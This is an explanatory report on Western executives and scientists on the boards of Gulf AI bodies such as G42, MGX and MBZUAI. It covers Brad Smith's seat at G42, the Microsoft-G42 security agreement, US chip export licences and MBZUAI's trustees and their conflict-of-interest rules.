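# Western executives and scientists on the boards of Gulf AI bodies

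## Who controls the Gulf's AI bodies and how outsiders get seats

The governments of the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar have backed AI companies, investment funds and universities, several of which have given board seats to executives and scientists who work mainly in the West. The best known is Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, who joined the board of the Abu Dhabi company G42 when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Such seats are disputed largely because of who else is on the board. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser, and American officials have worried about the company's links to China. One view is that a Western director can watch from the inside what happens to American technology, and another is that a few well-known outsiders make a body look respectable but have no power to steer it.

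Much of the dispute is about computer chips. The most advanced AI chips need a US export licence, which is the government's permission to send a controlled item to a particular foreign recipient. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides who gets one. The US requires licences because the chips can be used for weapons research or mass surveillance as well as for chatbots, and because US officials fear that chips sold to a friendly state may end up being used for China's benefit.

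### The bodies and their owners

G42 builds data centres and sells cloud and AI services. Its legal name is Group 42 Holding Ltd, and it is a private company registered in Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), a financial free zone with its own company law, according to the accounts of its listed subsidiary Presight, *Review Report and Condensed Consolidated Interim Financial Information* (2026). G42 lists four investors on its website without giving the size of their stakes: Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund; the American technology investor Silver Lake; Microsoft; and the family office of Ray Dalio, founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater. The Abu Dhabi Media Office calls Microsoft a minority shareholder. ADGM companies must report their ultimate owners to a registrar, but ADGM's *Beneficial Ownership and Control Regulations 2022* (2022) require the registrar to keep that register confidential.

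Tahnoon also chairs MGX, a state-backed investment fund. Abu Dhabi set it up in 2024 to invest up to $100 billion in AI infrastructure, semiconductors and related technology, according to Middle East AI News' *MBZUAI board change signals new phase in university's development*. MGX invests in the same industry that the outsiders come from. When its board met in October 2026, it reviewed the fund's part in a $65 billion funding round for Anthropic and the revenue growth of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Al Bayan's *طحنون بن زايد يترأس الاجتماع الثالث لمجلس إدارة «إم جي إكس»* (2026).

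The third Abu Dhabi body is a university, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI). The emirate created it by statute in 2019, attached it to the Executive Council (in effect the emirate's cabinet), and funds it through an annual appropriation.

Saudi Arabia's equivalent of G42 is Humain, which the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, launched in May 2025, the week of President Trump's visit. The fund owns Humain, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both, according to the press release in *FYI* (OMalia, 2025), an email that a consultancy sent on the fund's behalf.

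Tahnoon's posts reach well beyond AI. Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?* (2026) lists posts at the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, the state holding company ADQ, First Abu Dhabi Bank and the conglomerate International Holding Company, as well as G42 and MGX. He is a brother of the UAE's president and deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi. He still chaired the Investment Authority's board in late November 2026, according to Aletihad's *بحضور منصور بن زايد وخالد بن محمد بن زايد.. طحنون بن زايد* (2026). A Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2024) put his empire at $1.5 trillion. A Western director at G42 therefore deals with a chairman who controls a good part of the capital that Western technology firms and fund managers want to attract.

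### Directors, trustees and advisers

A director sits on a company's board, votes on its decisions and owes it legal duties. For G42, those duties come from ADGM's *Companies Regulations 2020* (2020), which closely follow the British Companies Act. A director must act within the powers the company has given, promote its success, exercise independent judgment, take reasonable care, avoid conflicts of interest, refuse benefits from third parties and declare any interest in a proposed transaction. As a G42 director, Smith owes these duties and his loyalty to G42, not to Microsoft or the US government. If the board considers a contract with Microsoft, he must declare his interest.

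Directors are appointed according to the company's articles of association and whatever its investors have negotiated. Large investors commonly secure the right to fill a seat. Under the regulations, shareholders can also remove a director by resolution, and the director can protest. In the British model, removal takes only a simple majority of votes, so the majority owners can remove any director whose seat has no contractual protection.

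ADGM's ownership rules define a nominee director as someone obliged to follow another person's instructions or wishes. Nominee directors have 15 days to tell the company whom they act for, and the company must pass the information on to the registrar. An investor's executive is not automatically a nominee, since an employer may put someone forward for a board and still leave them free to vote as they see fit. Outsiders cannot tell whether G42 has registered any of its directors as nominees, because the entries go into the same confidential register as the owners' names.

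Directors' pay is nearly as opaque. The company regulations contain a section on reporting it in the accounts, but ADGM said in its notes on the draft law that it had left out the British provisions on quoted companies and would put any extra requirements into listing rules. In Britain, those provisions require a company to publish each director's pay by name. Presight is listed and has to publish accounts every six months, but its parent is private and isn't subject to listing rules.

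Law No. 25 of 2019, printed in Abu Dhabi Government's *The Official Gazette* (2019), provides for a board of at least five trustees to supervise MBZUAI. The chairman of the Executive Council appoints them for renewable three-year terms. Trustees approve the university's strategy, academic programmes, research policy and partnerships with other institutions. They receive the draft budget and periodic performance reports, and they may found companies and borrow. The law leaves quorum and voting to the board's internal regulations. It contains no rules on conflicts of interest, trustees' pay or whether that pay must be disclosed.

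Practice already differs from that text. The crown prince of Abu Dhabi, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, chairs the Executive Council, but Tahnoon, the chairman of G42, issued the resolution that named the university's present trustees in February 2025. He did so under the president's directives and as chairman of the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, according to MBZUAI's *Tahnoon bin Zayed issues resolution to reconstitute Board of Trustees* (2025). That council was created in January 2024 and helps regulate AI in the emirate as well as make policy for it, according to Akin's *UAE President Issues Resolution Reconstituting AIATC* (2025). A later amendment may have transferred the power of appointment, or the ruler's instruction may have been enough.

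Advisers have the weakest position. An adviser has no vote, sees only the papers the host chooses to send, and has only the duties set out in a contract or letter of appointment. The MBZUAI law lets the trustees hire "consultants and experts", set their fees, and put people from outside the board on its committees, with no duty to publish the terms. If a company's directors habitually follow the instructions of someone who is not on the board, that person may count as a "shadow director", whom the ADGM regulations treat like a director for certain transactions, according to a summary of the rules on Mondaq. A scientist who only visits twice a year to comment on a research plan would not count as one.

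### Who sits on G42's board

G42's early board seems to have had few outsiders, if any. The directors G42 publicly named in April 2021 were Tahnoon, two senior Abu Dhabi officials and the chief executive, Peng Xiao. That month Silver Lake (2021) announced an investment in G42 and a related board seat for its co-chief executive, Egon Durban. The two firms did not disclose the terms. Silver Lake's *G42* page still lists the company as a current investment. Business Roundtable's biography, *Egon Durban*, lists nine board positions, including seats at G42, Dell, Waymo and City Football Group, the Abu Dhabi-controlled owner of Manchester City.

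The Media Office's account of the 2025 year-end meeting names seven directors. The table lists their main posts and their positions at the two sister bodies.

| G42 director, end of 2025 | Main post | Sits on G42's board as | Role at MGX | Role at MBZUAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed | UAE national security adviser | State official (chairman) | Chairman | Issued the resolution naming the trustees |
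| Khaldoon Al Mubarak | Chief executive of Mubadala | State official and investor | Vice-chairman | Chairman |
| Jassem Al Zaabi | Chairman of Abu Dhabi's Department of Finance | State official | Director | Trustee |
| Peng Xiao | Chief executive of G42 | Executive | Director | Trustee |
| Martin Edelman | General counsel of G42 USA; partner at the law firm Paul Hastings | Executive | Director | Trustee |
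| Brad Smith | President of Microsoft | Investor's executive | None | None |
| Egon Durban | Co-chief executive of Silver Lake | Investor's executive | None | None |

Nobody on this list is independent by the usual stock exchange standard, which requires a director to have no significant tie to the company or its owners. Smith and Durban come closest to being outsiders, but each works for a shareholder. Edelman is harder to place because he is an American lawyer and a partner in an international firm, but also holds a legal post inside the G42 group. A lawyer who works for the management is not well placed to check it.

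Edelman probably joined G42's board in 2025, sometime after February. Aletihad's *Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan chairs G42’s final board meeting of 2024* (2024) does not name him, and in February 2025 Middle East AI News described him as G42's group general counsel and an MGX director but did not mention a seat on G42's board.

Aletihad lists Dalio among the directors in November 2024, but the Media Office's account of the 2025 meeting leaves him out. When he joined is uncertain. Silver Lake's April 2021 announcement does not mention him, but its list of directors may be incomplete. His ties to Abu Dhabi are much older than G42, since the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority was one of Bridgewater's main early backers. Gulf News reported that he was exploring an investment partnership with G42 while planning an Abu Dhabi branch of his family office. Advisor Perspectives reported that talks on the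 venture had stalled by October 2024, although several employees had by then moved between the two firms. He was still a director a month after that report. He has probably left since, but both accounts introduce their lists with "including", and the 2024 list omits even Xiao, who had been a director since at least 2021. G42 still names the Dalio Family Office as an investor. Even if Dalio is still on the board, he is a shareholder with his own business in the emirate, so he would not be the independent director the board lacks.

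### The same few officials

Five of G42's seven directors also have roles at MGX. Four of them, Al Mubarak, Al Zaabi, Xiao and Edelman, attended the MGX board meeting that Tahnoon chaired in October 2026. The same four became or remained trustees of MBZUAI in the reshuffle of February 2025. The university's nine-member board also includes two more Abu Dhabi officials and the university's president, which leaves two seats for people whose main post is plainly in the West.

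Al Mubarak holds several overlapping roles. He heads the fund that invests in G42 and sits on G42's board. As chairman of the university's trustees, he submits its budget to the Executive Council, of which he is a member. He is also the UAE president's special envoy to China, according to the biography published alongside Xing (2025), the university president's welcome to the new trustees. That post may interest an American official more than the others if the official wants to know whether G42 has really turned away from Chinese partners. It means that a person responsible for good relations with Beijing takes part in G42's decisions, with one vote, the same as Smith. This is not evidence of wrongdoing, since a state that trades heavily with both the United States and China needs envoys to both.

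The overlap is useful to Abu Dhabi because a handful of trusted people can match the fund's purchases to the company's data centres and the university's research without much negotiation. It also limits what outsiders learn. Smith and Durban can see G42's papers, but neither sits at MGX, and a plan that the officials have settled there or in the government's AI council may be nearly complete when it reaches G42's board.

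### What two votes out of seven can do

If each director has one vote and a simple majority decides, two outsiders cannot block a sale, a partnership or any other decision that the other five directors support. They also cannot choose the chairman or the chief executive on their own. Adding Edelman's or Dalio's vote would not change the result.

Outside directors see the board's papers, can question management in front of the chairman and can have an objection entered in the minutes, which ADGM companies must keep. They can also resign, which is a serious threat from someone as prominent as Smith because American officials would want to know why. How often any of this happens is unknown. The public accounts of the two year-end meetings mention no disagreement. In 2024 the directors "reviewed and endorsed" the company's governance and financial strategies, and in 2025 they "reaffirmed" their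 confidence in its management. State media would be unlikely to report a quarrel, so the lack of any mention is weak evidence either way.

Outside trustees at MBZUAI can do even less, because the board has less to decide. Its strategy must be consistent with "the policy of the Emirate and State". The Executive Council must approve the budget, student fees, internal financial and staff regulations, and any new branch. One of the council's members, Mansoor Al Mansoori, is also chief executive of G42 International, a division of G42. Trustees have more freedom in academic matters, such as which programmes to open and on what terms to admit students, and a scientist's opinion may well persuade the board on these.

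A minority investor who wants more than a voice on the board has to get it by contract. Shareholder agreements often require a particular investor's consent for decisions such as issuing new shares or selling a major business, and this veto applies however few seats the investor has. Silver Lake may have one at G42, but the terms of its investment are private. Microsoft has a binding security agreement with G42, drawn up in consultation with the US and UAE governments, which applies regardless of how Smith votes.

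## Microsoft's seat on the G42 board

The security agreement was part of a larger deal. On 16 April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42 and that Smith would join the board. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The two companies also promised to support a $1 billion fund to build AI skills among developers in the UAE and the wider region.

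Deccan Herald's *Microsoft makes high-stakes play in tech cold war with Emirates AI deal*, a reprinted New York Times report, says that in return G42 got permission to sell Microsoft services that run on powerful AI chips. The chips would stay in Microsoft's own data centre in the UAE, so at first G42 would get computing power but no hardware. Microsoft could expect to recover much of its $1.5 billion as G42 paid its Azure bills, according to Axios' *U.S., Microsoft elbow China's AI in Gulf* (2024).

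G42 may not have needed Microsoft's money. In interviews in Abu Dhabi in late 2024 for *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, G42's executives said they had wanted only a partnership. Microsoft's executives said their company's leaders decided to invest after seeing G42's plans for a large data centre in Kenya. The shareholding gave Microsoft a board seat, which a contract to supply cloud services would not normally have done.

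The US government also wanted the deal. In 2023 White House security aides had asked technology executives how to encourage partnerships with foreign firms that China was courting. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, travelled to the UAE twice to discuss security terms. It is unclear who first proposed a seat for Smith.

### G42's break with Chinese suppliers

G42 began distancing itself from China before Microsoft invested. In November 2023 the New York Times reported on G42's ties to Chinese companies, including Huawei, which is under US sanctions. Weeks later G42 announced it would cut ties with Chinese suppliers, and its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times, "We cannot work with both sides", according to Fortune (2024).

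Accounts differ on when G42 sold its stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Axios puts the sale in February 2024. A G42 representative told the CSIS researchers that the company had sold its holdings in ByteDance and two other Chinese firms, xFusion and Honor, in November 2023. In February, G42's investment arm told the Financial Times that it had already divested from China, so that may just be when the news came out. On either date, the sale came before the Microsoft deal.

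The April agreement then committed G42 to stop using Huawei's telecoms equipment. G42 valued the Chinese hardware it scrapped at $1.7 billion to $2 billion, although one of its representatives admitted that a good part of it had already lost much of its value. Microsoft officials said their own staff had watched Huawei equipment leave G42's buildings. They have an interest in saying so, but their account is better evidence than exists for most of G42's promises. Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called the deal a "positive development" in June 2024 because it had pushed Huawei out.

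The share sales are less convincing. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that G42's Chinese holdings had gone to Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi investment vehicle that Sheikh Tahnoon also oversees, and CSIS judged this to be closer to a reorganisation than a true divestment. Smith's seat on the G42 board does not give him access to Lunate's accounts. The commitments in the deal bind G42 but, as far as anyone has reported, none of the other companies its chairman oversees.

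Not all of G42's business partners have broken with China either. When the researchers visited, the state telecoms company e& co-owned Khazna, the G42 subsidiary that builds data centres for Microsoft. The telecoms company had signed a new memorandum with Huawei in February 2024.

### The Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement

The Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement is between Microsoft and G42, and no government is a party to it. It requires each company to give security assurances to its home government, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024), which carried a Reuters interview with Smith. Raimondo said that US officials had received extensive briefings and were comfortable with the terms, and that the agreement did not authorise any transfer of chips or AI models. Controlled chips would still need export licences.

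Microsoft says both companies must meet or exceed US standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, technology transfer, data protection, responsible AI and customer checks. The more specific terms reported in the press apply almost entirely to G42.

| Subject | Reported term | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese equipment | G42 stops using Huawei telecoms equipment | Deccan Herald |
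| Surveillance | G42 may not use the technology for surveillance | Deccan Herald |
| Governments and militaries | G42 needs permission before sharing the technology with them | Deccan Herald |
| Customers | G42 checks who is using the technology and bars Chinese firms from training AI models with it | Free Malaysia Today |
| Changes in the law | G42 complies with US rules as they evolve | Free Malaysia Today |
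| Audit | Microsoft may audit G42's use of its technology | Deccan Herald |
| Breach | Microsoft may impose financial penalties and enforce them through arbitration in London | Free Malaysia Today |

G42 must ask Microsoft for permission before sharing the technology with another government or an army, according to CSIS. Microsoft, a private company, therefore makes a decision that a government ministry would make in the arms trade.

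The promise of responsible AI is the vaguest, and the ban on surveillance is the closest to a concrete rule. The ban matters because G42 has faced spying allegations over its ties to a phone app, according to Fortune's *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024). It is also hard to enforce. Core42, G42's cloud subsidiary, adds encryption to Azure so that foreign governments cannot read Emirati data even if they obtain it. An auditor could presumably still see who the customers are and how much computing they buy, but might learn little about how they use it.

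Microsoft audits the data centres, and contractors to the US Defense Department also test them for weaknesses that China could exploit, according to a Semafor report that CSIS cites. G42 says it has voluntarily adopted more than 100 security controls from a catalogue published by the US standards institute, NIST. The researchers toured one data centre on a visit that the UAE embassy helped to arrange, and found nothing to contradict the companies' claim that its security matched ordinary American commercial practice. They doubted whether that level of security would stop a determined state, and said they could not judge the controls without more technical detail.

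The penalty clause has some force because Microsoft would not have to sue G42, which is chaired by a senior member of the ruling family, in that family's own courts. Microsoft also says it could seize G42's assets in many countries. But Microsoft would have to decide to bring the case. The US government is not a party to the contract, so its own remedy would be to refuse or withdraw export licences.

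Neither company had published the safeguards when Smith gave his Reuters interview in May 2024, and the public descriptions since then have been summaries that do not give the size of the penalties or define a breach. Microsoft says it consulted members of Congress and staff from both parties while drafting the agreement and changed it in response, although some lawmakers complained that the executive branch had not fully briefed them.

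### Smith on chips and model weights

Smith presented the arrangement as a way for an American company to keep hold of American technology. He told the New York Times that the US was "quite naturally concerned" that a trusted US company should guard the most important technology. In the Reuters interview, he said that a second phase, with no firm timeline, could include the export of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its developer's permission. At the time, US export rules covered advanced chips but not models.

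Smith also admitted that nobody yet knew how to fully protect the weights. A computer cannot keep them encrypted while it is using them, and he thought a technical solution was at least a year away. One alternative was a "vault within a vault", a separate part of the data centre for the chips and weights, with restricted physical access.

When asked how the Commerce Department would approve the next steps, Smith called the provisions "informal" and said Raimondo made it fairly clear what she approved or rejected. Relying on an informal understanding with her was a weak basis for a long partnership, since she left office eight months later. Smith expected broader export rules to replace the arrangement eventually.

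Some model weights have probably reached the UAE by another route. In November 2025 Microsoft wrote that it was using its chips there to provide access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, as well as its own, and a chip can run a model only after loading its weights. Those weights would be in Microsoft's data centres and under its control, which is a smaller step than handing them to G42. Microsoft did not mention a second phase in the post.

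### What the seat adds to the contract

The audit right lets Microsoft check what G42 does with Microsoft's technology. A director also sees budgets, proposed partnerships and plans that have nothing to do with Microsoft. Soliman (2024) argued in *China, the US, and the battle for Middle Eastern technology* that the seat would let Smith see more of G42's operations, plans and direction. Soliman, an analyst at the Middle East Institute who also works for a consultancy with a Middle East practice, considered the whole deal a model for other Gulf states.

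G42 executives told the CSIS researchers that they wanted to build 10 to 100 times more data centre capacity than their agreement with Microsoft provided for, with other partners if necessary. G42 was already the largest customer of the American chip company Cerebras, and was working with Qualcomm so that its customers would not have to care whose chips they were using. If G42 were moving away from Microsoft, or back towards Chinese suppliers, the first signs might well appear in the board's papers, which a director would see.

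Smith also gets regular personal access to Tahnoon. The seat belongs to Microsoft and Smith currently fills it, according to the Reuters report *Microsoft plans over $10bn Gulf investment with focus on resilience* (2026), carried by Geo News. The access would presumably pass to another executive if Smith left.

Smith may not be free to share what he learns on the board. Under English company law, the model for ADGM's, a director generally cannot pass confidential board papers to the shareholder that nominated him unless the company agrees. Investors often negotiate that permission in advance, and Microsoft may have done so, but that would not automatically let Smith tell the Commerce Department. A director is also poorly placed to catch the misuse that American officials fear most. A Chinese customer could rent computing power remotely through an intermediary while the chips stayed where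 the licence required, and the rental would not appear on a board agenda.

Microsoft's power to block G42's actions comes from their contract and from G42's reliance on Microsoft's cloud and chips, and the board seat does not add to it.

### Microsoft as investor, supplier and partner

The argument that the seat is a safeguard depends on Smith scrutinising G42, but as a board member he owes the company his loyalty. His employer, Microsoft, also owns shares in G42 and sells it cloud services. In late 2024, Khazna was building three data centres for Microsoft with a combined capacity of 160 megawatts. In March 2025, Microsoft and Core42 signed a multi-year contract to run a cloud system for the Abu Dhabi government, with Tahnoon present, according to the Department of Government Enablement – Abu Dhabi (2025). G42 also hired its chief strategy officer, Ali Dalloul, after he had spent three decades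 at Microsoft.

Suppose an audit found that one of G42's customers was secretly training models for a Chinese firm. Microsoft would have to penalise G42, which it partly owns and whose construction arm it depends on. Reporting the breach to the US government could also put Microsoft's chip licences at risk. Microsoft therefore has reason to prevent a breach, but also to settle one quietly if it happens.

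Smith has also campaigned for policies that would help both companies. In July 2025 he warned the US against new export controls and suggested that the Trump administration expand or copy its AI deal with the UAE (Export Compliance Daily, *Microsoft President Hopes US Builds on AI Chip Deal With UAE*, 2025). He told the same Washington audience that he hoped the partnership would bring prosperity to the Middle East (Combs, *Microsoft’s president says UAE AI partnership will advance Middle East prosperity*, 2025). Microsoft has its own reasons to want looser rules, and Smith may well hold these views sincerely. But G42 wants the same chips, so an official listening to him could not easily tell whether he was speaking as Microsoft's president or as a G42 director.

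A few weeks earlier, he had told G42's own conference by video that the $1.5 billion was more than a financial decision and was a commitment to the company and its people, according to Mid-East.info's *Sam Altman, Brad Smith and 2,400+ Attendees Join G42’s ‘Supercharged’ AI Summit* (2025). Such remarks are normal for a director but not for an inspector.

Microsoft responds that its commercial interests align with American security. It says it obtained its chip licences largely because of the work it did to meet their security conditions, and a serious leak would put those licences at risk. Its executives also told the CSIS researchers that Chinese companies would have supplied the UAE if Microsoft had not. One executive argued that American cloud and AI systems would soon be so hard to replace that the UAE could not easily go back to Huawei. The researchers were sceptical, because a company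 as rich as G42 can hire engineers to switch suppliers, and G42 was already using several kinds of chip.

The answer is persuasive about large, obvious breaches, where Microsoft would have far more to lose than its stake. It is weaker for ambiguous cases, such as a customer with unclear Chinese ownership or a police contract that might amount to surveillance, because Microsoft would be judging a partner whose growth it profits from. It also assumes that Microsoft can keep its own systems secure. Shortly before the deal, a US government review board had sharply criticised the company over a hack that gave Chinese attackers access to senior American officials' data. The seat alone is therefore a poor safeguard. The licence conditions are a stronger one because the US government can enforce them whatever Microsoft prefers.

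### Chip licences and spending since 2024

Microsoft obtained its first licences to bring advanced Nvidia chips into the UAE under President Biden. They allowed it to accumulate computing power equivalent to 21,500 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, through a mix of A100s, H100s and H200s. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s in newer GB300 chips, bringing the total to 81,900, nearly four times the original amount.

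Fortune (2025) described the second batch as more than 60,000 chips, but the number of GB300s must be much smaller, since each has the computing power of many A100s. The announcement on 3 November came a day after the broadcast of an interview in which Trump appeared to rule out exporting such chips, but Microsoft already had its licences by then. The chips are for Microsoft's own data centres, and G42 needed separate authorisation to buy any. Microsoft called its approval a "first step" for Emirati access (Semafor, *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval 'first step' for Emirati access*).

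On the same day, Microsoft announced that its investment and spending in the UAE would total $15.2 billion from 2023 to the end of 2029. The G42 stake accounts for about a tenth of that.

| Billions of dollars | Stake in G42 | Data centres and other capital spending | Local operating costs and cost of goods sold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | 1.5 | More than 4.6 | More than 1.2 | Just over 7.3 |
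| 2026 to 2029 | None listed | More than 5.5 | Almost 2.4 | More than 7.9 |

Smith said that AI data centres took the biggest share "by far", according to The Standard's *Microsoft to invest over US15bln in UAE*. The Abu Dhabi Media Office reported that G42's board, at its 2025 year-end meeting, had highlighted the "US$15.2 billion strategic investment by Microsoft". The same sentence called Microsoft a minority shareholder, so a reader could easily conclude that G42 had received ten times what it did. The office's November account had listed the $1.5 billion stake separately. G42 does gain indirectly from the rest of the money, since its subsidiary Khazna builds data centres for Microsoft, but Microsoft gets no shares or votes in return for paying for that work.

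In February 2025, Microsoft and G42 also founded the Responsible AI Future Foundation in Abu Dhabi with MBZUAI, as part of their partnership's work on responsible AI. The foundation funds or conducts research on the technical and ethical sides of AI, drafts frameworks for its use, and co-hosted a summit in the city that November. It may produce useful standards for countries that have few of their own, but it is not an independent check on G42, which co-founded it.

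After the Iran war began on 28 February 2026, attacks hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain and the UAE. In September Smith said that Microsoft was keeping all its pre-war investment plans and adding to them, with more than $10 billion for the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait by 2030, according to Geo News. He declined to break the sum down by country, partly for security reasons. The sum covers both capital and operating costs, according to TradeArabia's *Microsoft commits over $10bn to Middle East AI, cloud expansion* (2026). Microsoft had already promised more than $7.9 billion for the UAE alone over nearly the same period. The new figure probably includes most of that money, so adding it to the $15.2 billion would count the money twice.

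Warner (2026), in *Microsoft doubles down on investment in the Gulf*, called the plan very small compared with global AI spending, but also a vote of confidence in a region whose technology ambitions the war had put in doubt. Smith, who was still on G42's board, said the Middle East had an "opportunity to lead" (Combs, 2026, *Microsoft announces technology framework with UAE, Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia*). Microsoft was also working with Saudi Arabia's Humain and Qatar's national AI company, Qai, but he said it did not plan to invest capital in either, so it would not have a shareholder's claim to a seat on their boards.

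## University trustees and advisers in Abu Dhabi, Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Smith has his seat at G42 because Microsoft bought shares. Trustees and advisers usually bring no capital, so Gulf institutions pick them for their expertise, contacts or reputation. MBZUAI first relied on well-known professors, but its board is now mostly officials and G42 executives.

### MBZUAI's boards of 2019 and 2025

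When Abu Dhabi announced MBZUAI on 16 October 2019, four of the seven trustees it named were professors at foreign universities, according to PR Newswire's *Abu Dhabi Announces the Establishment of the World's First Graduate Level AI* (2019). They were Michael Brady of Oxford, who was also MBZUAI's interim president, Anil Jain of Michigan State University, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Daniela Rus, who directs the computer science and AI laboratory at MIT. The other three were Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist based in Beijing; Peng Xiao of G42; and the chairman, Sultan Al Jaber, a government minister.

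The professors on the new university's board gave it credibility before it had any students. Times Higher Education's *UAE claims world first with AI-focused university* (2019) reported that the board included AI experts from MIT, Michigan State and Tsinghua.

By May 2023, according to MBZUAI (2023), Yao had left and Mansoor Al Mansoori, then chairman of Abu Dhabi's health department, had joined. Al Jaber, Brady, Jain and Lee left in February 2025. Only Rus and Xiao stayed on the nine-member board, alongside seven new trustees.

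| Trustees | October 2019 | May 2023 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professors at foreign universities | Brady, Jain, Rus, Yao | Brady, Jain, Rus | Rus |
| Executives and investors based abroad | Lee | Lee | Lisa Su |
| G42 executives | Xiao | Xiao | Xiao, Martin Edelman |
| UAE officials | Al Jaber | Al Jaber, Al Mansoori | Khaldoon Al Mubarak, Jassem Al Zaabi, Saif Ghobash, Rima Al Mokarrab Al Muhairi |
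| MBZUAI's own president | Brady (interim, listed above) | None | Eric Xing |

Foreign professors went from four of seven trustees to one of nine, while officials and G42 executives went from two to six. Some of the new trustees work for other trustees. Al Muhairi heads a unit of the Executive Affairs Authority, a government agency that Al Mubarak chairs, and Edelman works under Xiao at G42. Ghobash is secretary general of the Executive Council, which approves the budget.

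Middle East AI News interpreted the reshuffle as a move to bring the university closer to the emirate's investment strategy. Xing welcomed the new board, saying it would help with "accelerated growth". He planned to add undergraduate degrees and new subjects such as public health, energy and advanced computing, and for that he needs people who can find money and get approvals. The new trustees can do both, but they are less well placed to judge the quality of researchers, so the board now depends heavily on Rus and Xing for that.

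The university has also lost its early Chinese connections. Besides Yao and Lee, it originally had an Alibaba scientist on a separate advisory board, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi announces the establishment of the Mohamed bin Zayed University*. The timing roughly fits G42's break with Chinese suppliers, but Brady and Jain left in the same reshuffle as Lee, so his departure is weak evidence of a deliberate purge. The student body remained international, and in 2022–23 its 258 students included 45 from China and 45 from the UAE.

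The board has probably changed little since 2025. In March 2026 AMD still listed Su as a trustee, and in August MBZUAI's website still showed Al Mubarak as chairman. Su's profile on the site, *Lisa Su*, was still up in September, but it is poor evidence of current membership because it seems out of date. It lists her as vice-chair of the Semiconductor Industry Association, which she now chairs. If the trustees' three-year terms began with the resolution that named them, they run until February 2028.

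### What the trustees supervise

Under the founding law published by the Abu Dhabi Government, trustees decide academic matters, grant degrees and appoint the external auditors. They also nominate the university's president, whom the chairman of the Executive Council appoints. The previous board met quarterly.

Between meetings, the chairman has considerable power. MBZUAI's *Delegation of Authority Policy* (2022), which sets out who may approve what, refers to the chairman any transaction or decision it does not mention. He also approves the list of people who can sign for the university's bank accounts. If those rules still apply, Al Mubarak can settle matters that Rus and Su may hear about only at the next meeting, or not at all.

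The university has also changed how it describes the board. MBZUAI's older page, *Leadership and governance*, emphasised the trustees' power to supervise the university's affairs. The current page, *Leading with purpose*, introduces them as a "bridge between the University and the world" who interpret the institution to the public. American universities often describe their trustees in similar terms, and the legal powers of MBZUAI's trustees have not changed. But the new description better fits a famous chip executive, who is better suited to representing a university abroad than to reviewing its internal regulations.

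### Lisa Su as trustee and chip seller

Su is chair and chief executive of AMD, the American company that competes most directly with Nvidia in AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *AMD CEO Lisa Su joins board of Arabian AI university* suggested that the appointment could help her find new buyers for Instinct, AMD's line of AI processors. This was an inference, but several of her fellow trustees are obvious potential customers. Xiao's company buys a lot of computing power, and Al Zaabi chairs the telecoms group e&. Al Mubarak's fund, Mubadala, controls GlobalFoundries, a chipmaker that began as AMD's manufacturing arm.

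In May 2025, three months after Su became an MBZUAI trustee, AMD and Saudi Arabia's Humain announced plans to spend up to $10 billion on 500 megawatts of AI computing over five years. The deal shows how much a chip company can earn from a single state-backed buyer in the Gulf, but it is not evidence that the trusteeship brings in orders, because Humain has no evident connection to MBZUAI.

Before Su joined the board, MBZUAI stated that its trustees had "no financial investment in the university". The introduction to the current leadership page does not repeat this. The statement did not rule out commercial ties, since a supplier can profit from a university without investing in it. Xiao was already a trustee at the time, and Inception, a G42 subsidiary, developed a Hindi language model with the university.

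Su's pay depends on AMD's results. Bonuses and shares made up about 96% of her target pay for 2025, and revenue was among the main measures AMD used to set executives' pay, according to AMD's *2026 Notice of Meeting and Proxy Statement* (2026). One university's purchases would hardly affect a company of AMD's size, but a large order from G42 or another state-backed company might. The trustees who could influence such an order don't need a university vote to place it.

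### Which conflict rules apply to her

MBZUAI's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2021) is public but covers only employees and students. Its broad definition of an interest includes career advancement, professional reputation and access to privileged information. Employees and students must disclose a conflict in writing, take no part in the matter until someone resolves it, and submit a disclosure form every year. A line manager or supervising academic decides how to handle the conflict. Trustees have neither, so this procedure would not work for them even if the university extended it.

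For some time the online version of the policy also lacked its most important sections, which cover principles, how to recognise a conflict of interest and the duty to disclose one. The university restored them on 17 February 2025, 15 days after the new board was announced, but there is no sign that the two events were connected.

The *Delegation of Authority Policy* covers trustees. It defines a conflict as a transaction in which a board member, committee member or employee has a personal interest that might clash, or appear to clash, with the university's. Anyone with a conflict may not approve the transaction, and this rule overrides every other power in the document. If MBZUAI bought AMD processors and the contract came to the board, Su presumably could not approve it.

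The protection has gaps. The policy bars the conflicted person from approving a purchase but does not expressly bar a trustee from discussing it, and a few remarks from AMD's chief executive about which chips to buy might matter more than her vote. It refers to "the applicable MBZUAI policy" for handling a declared conflict, but the published one does not cover trustees. The board may have stricter rules in its bylaws. The delegation policy was on one of the university's web servers, but it was not written for the public, and every page is labelled "ADNOC Classification: Internal". ADNOC is Abu Dhabi's national oil company, which Al Jaber ran while he chaired the trustees, so the university may have borrowed a template.

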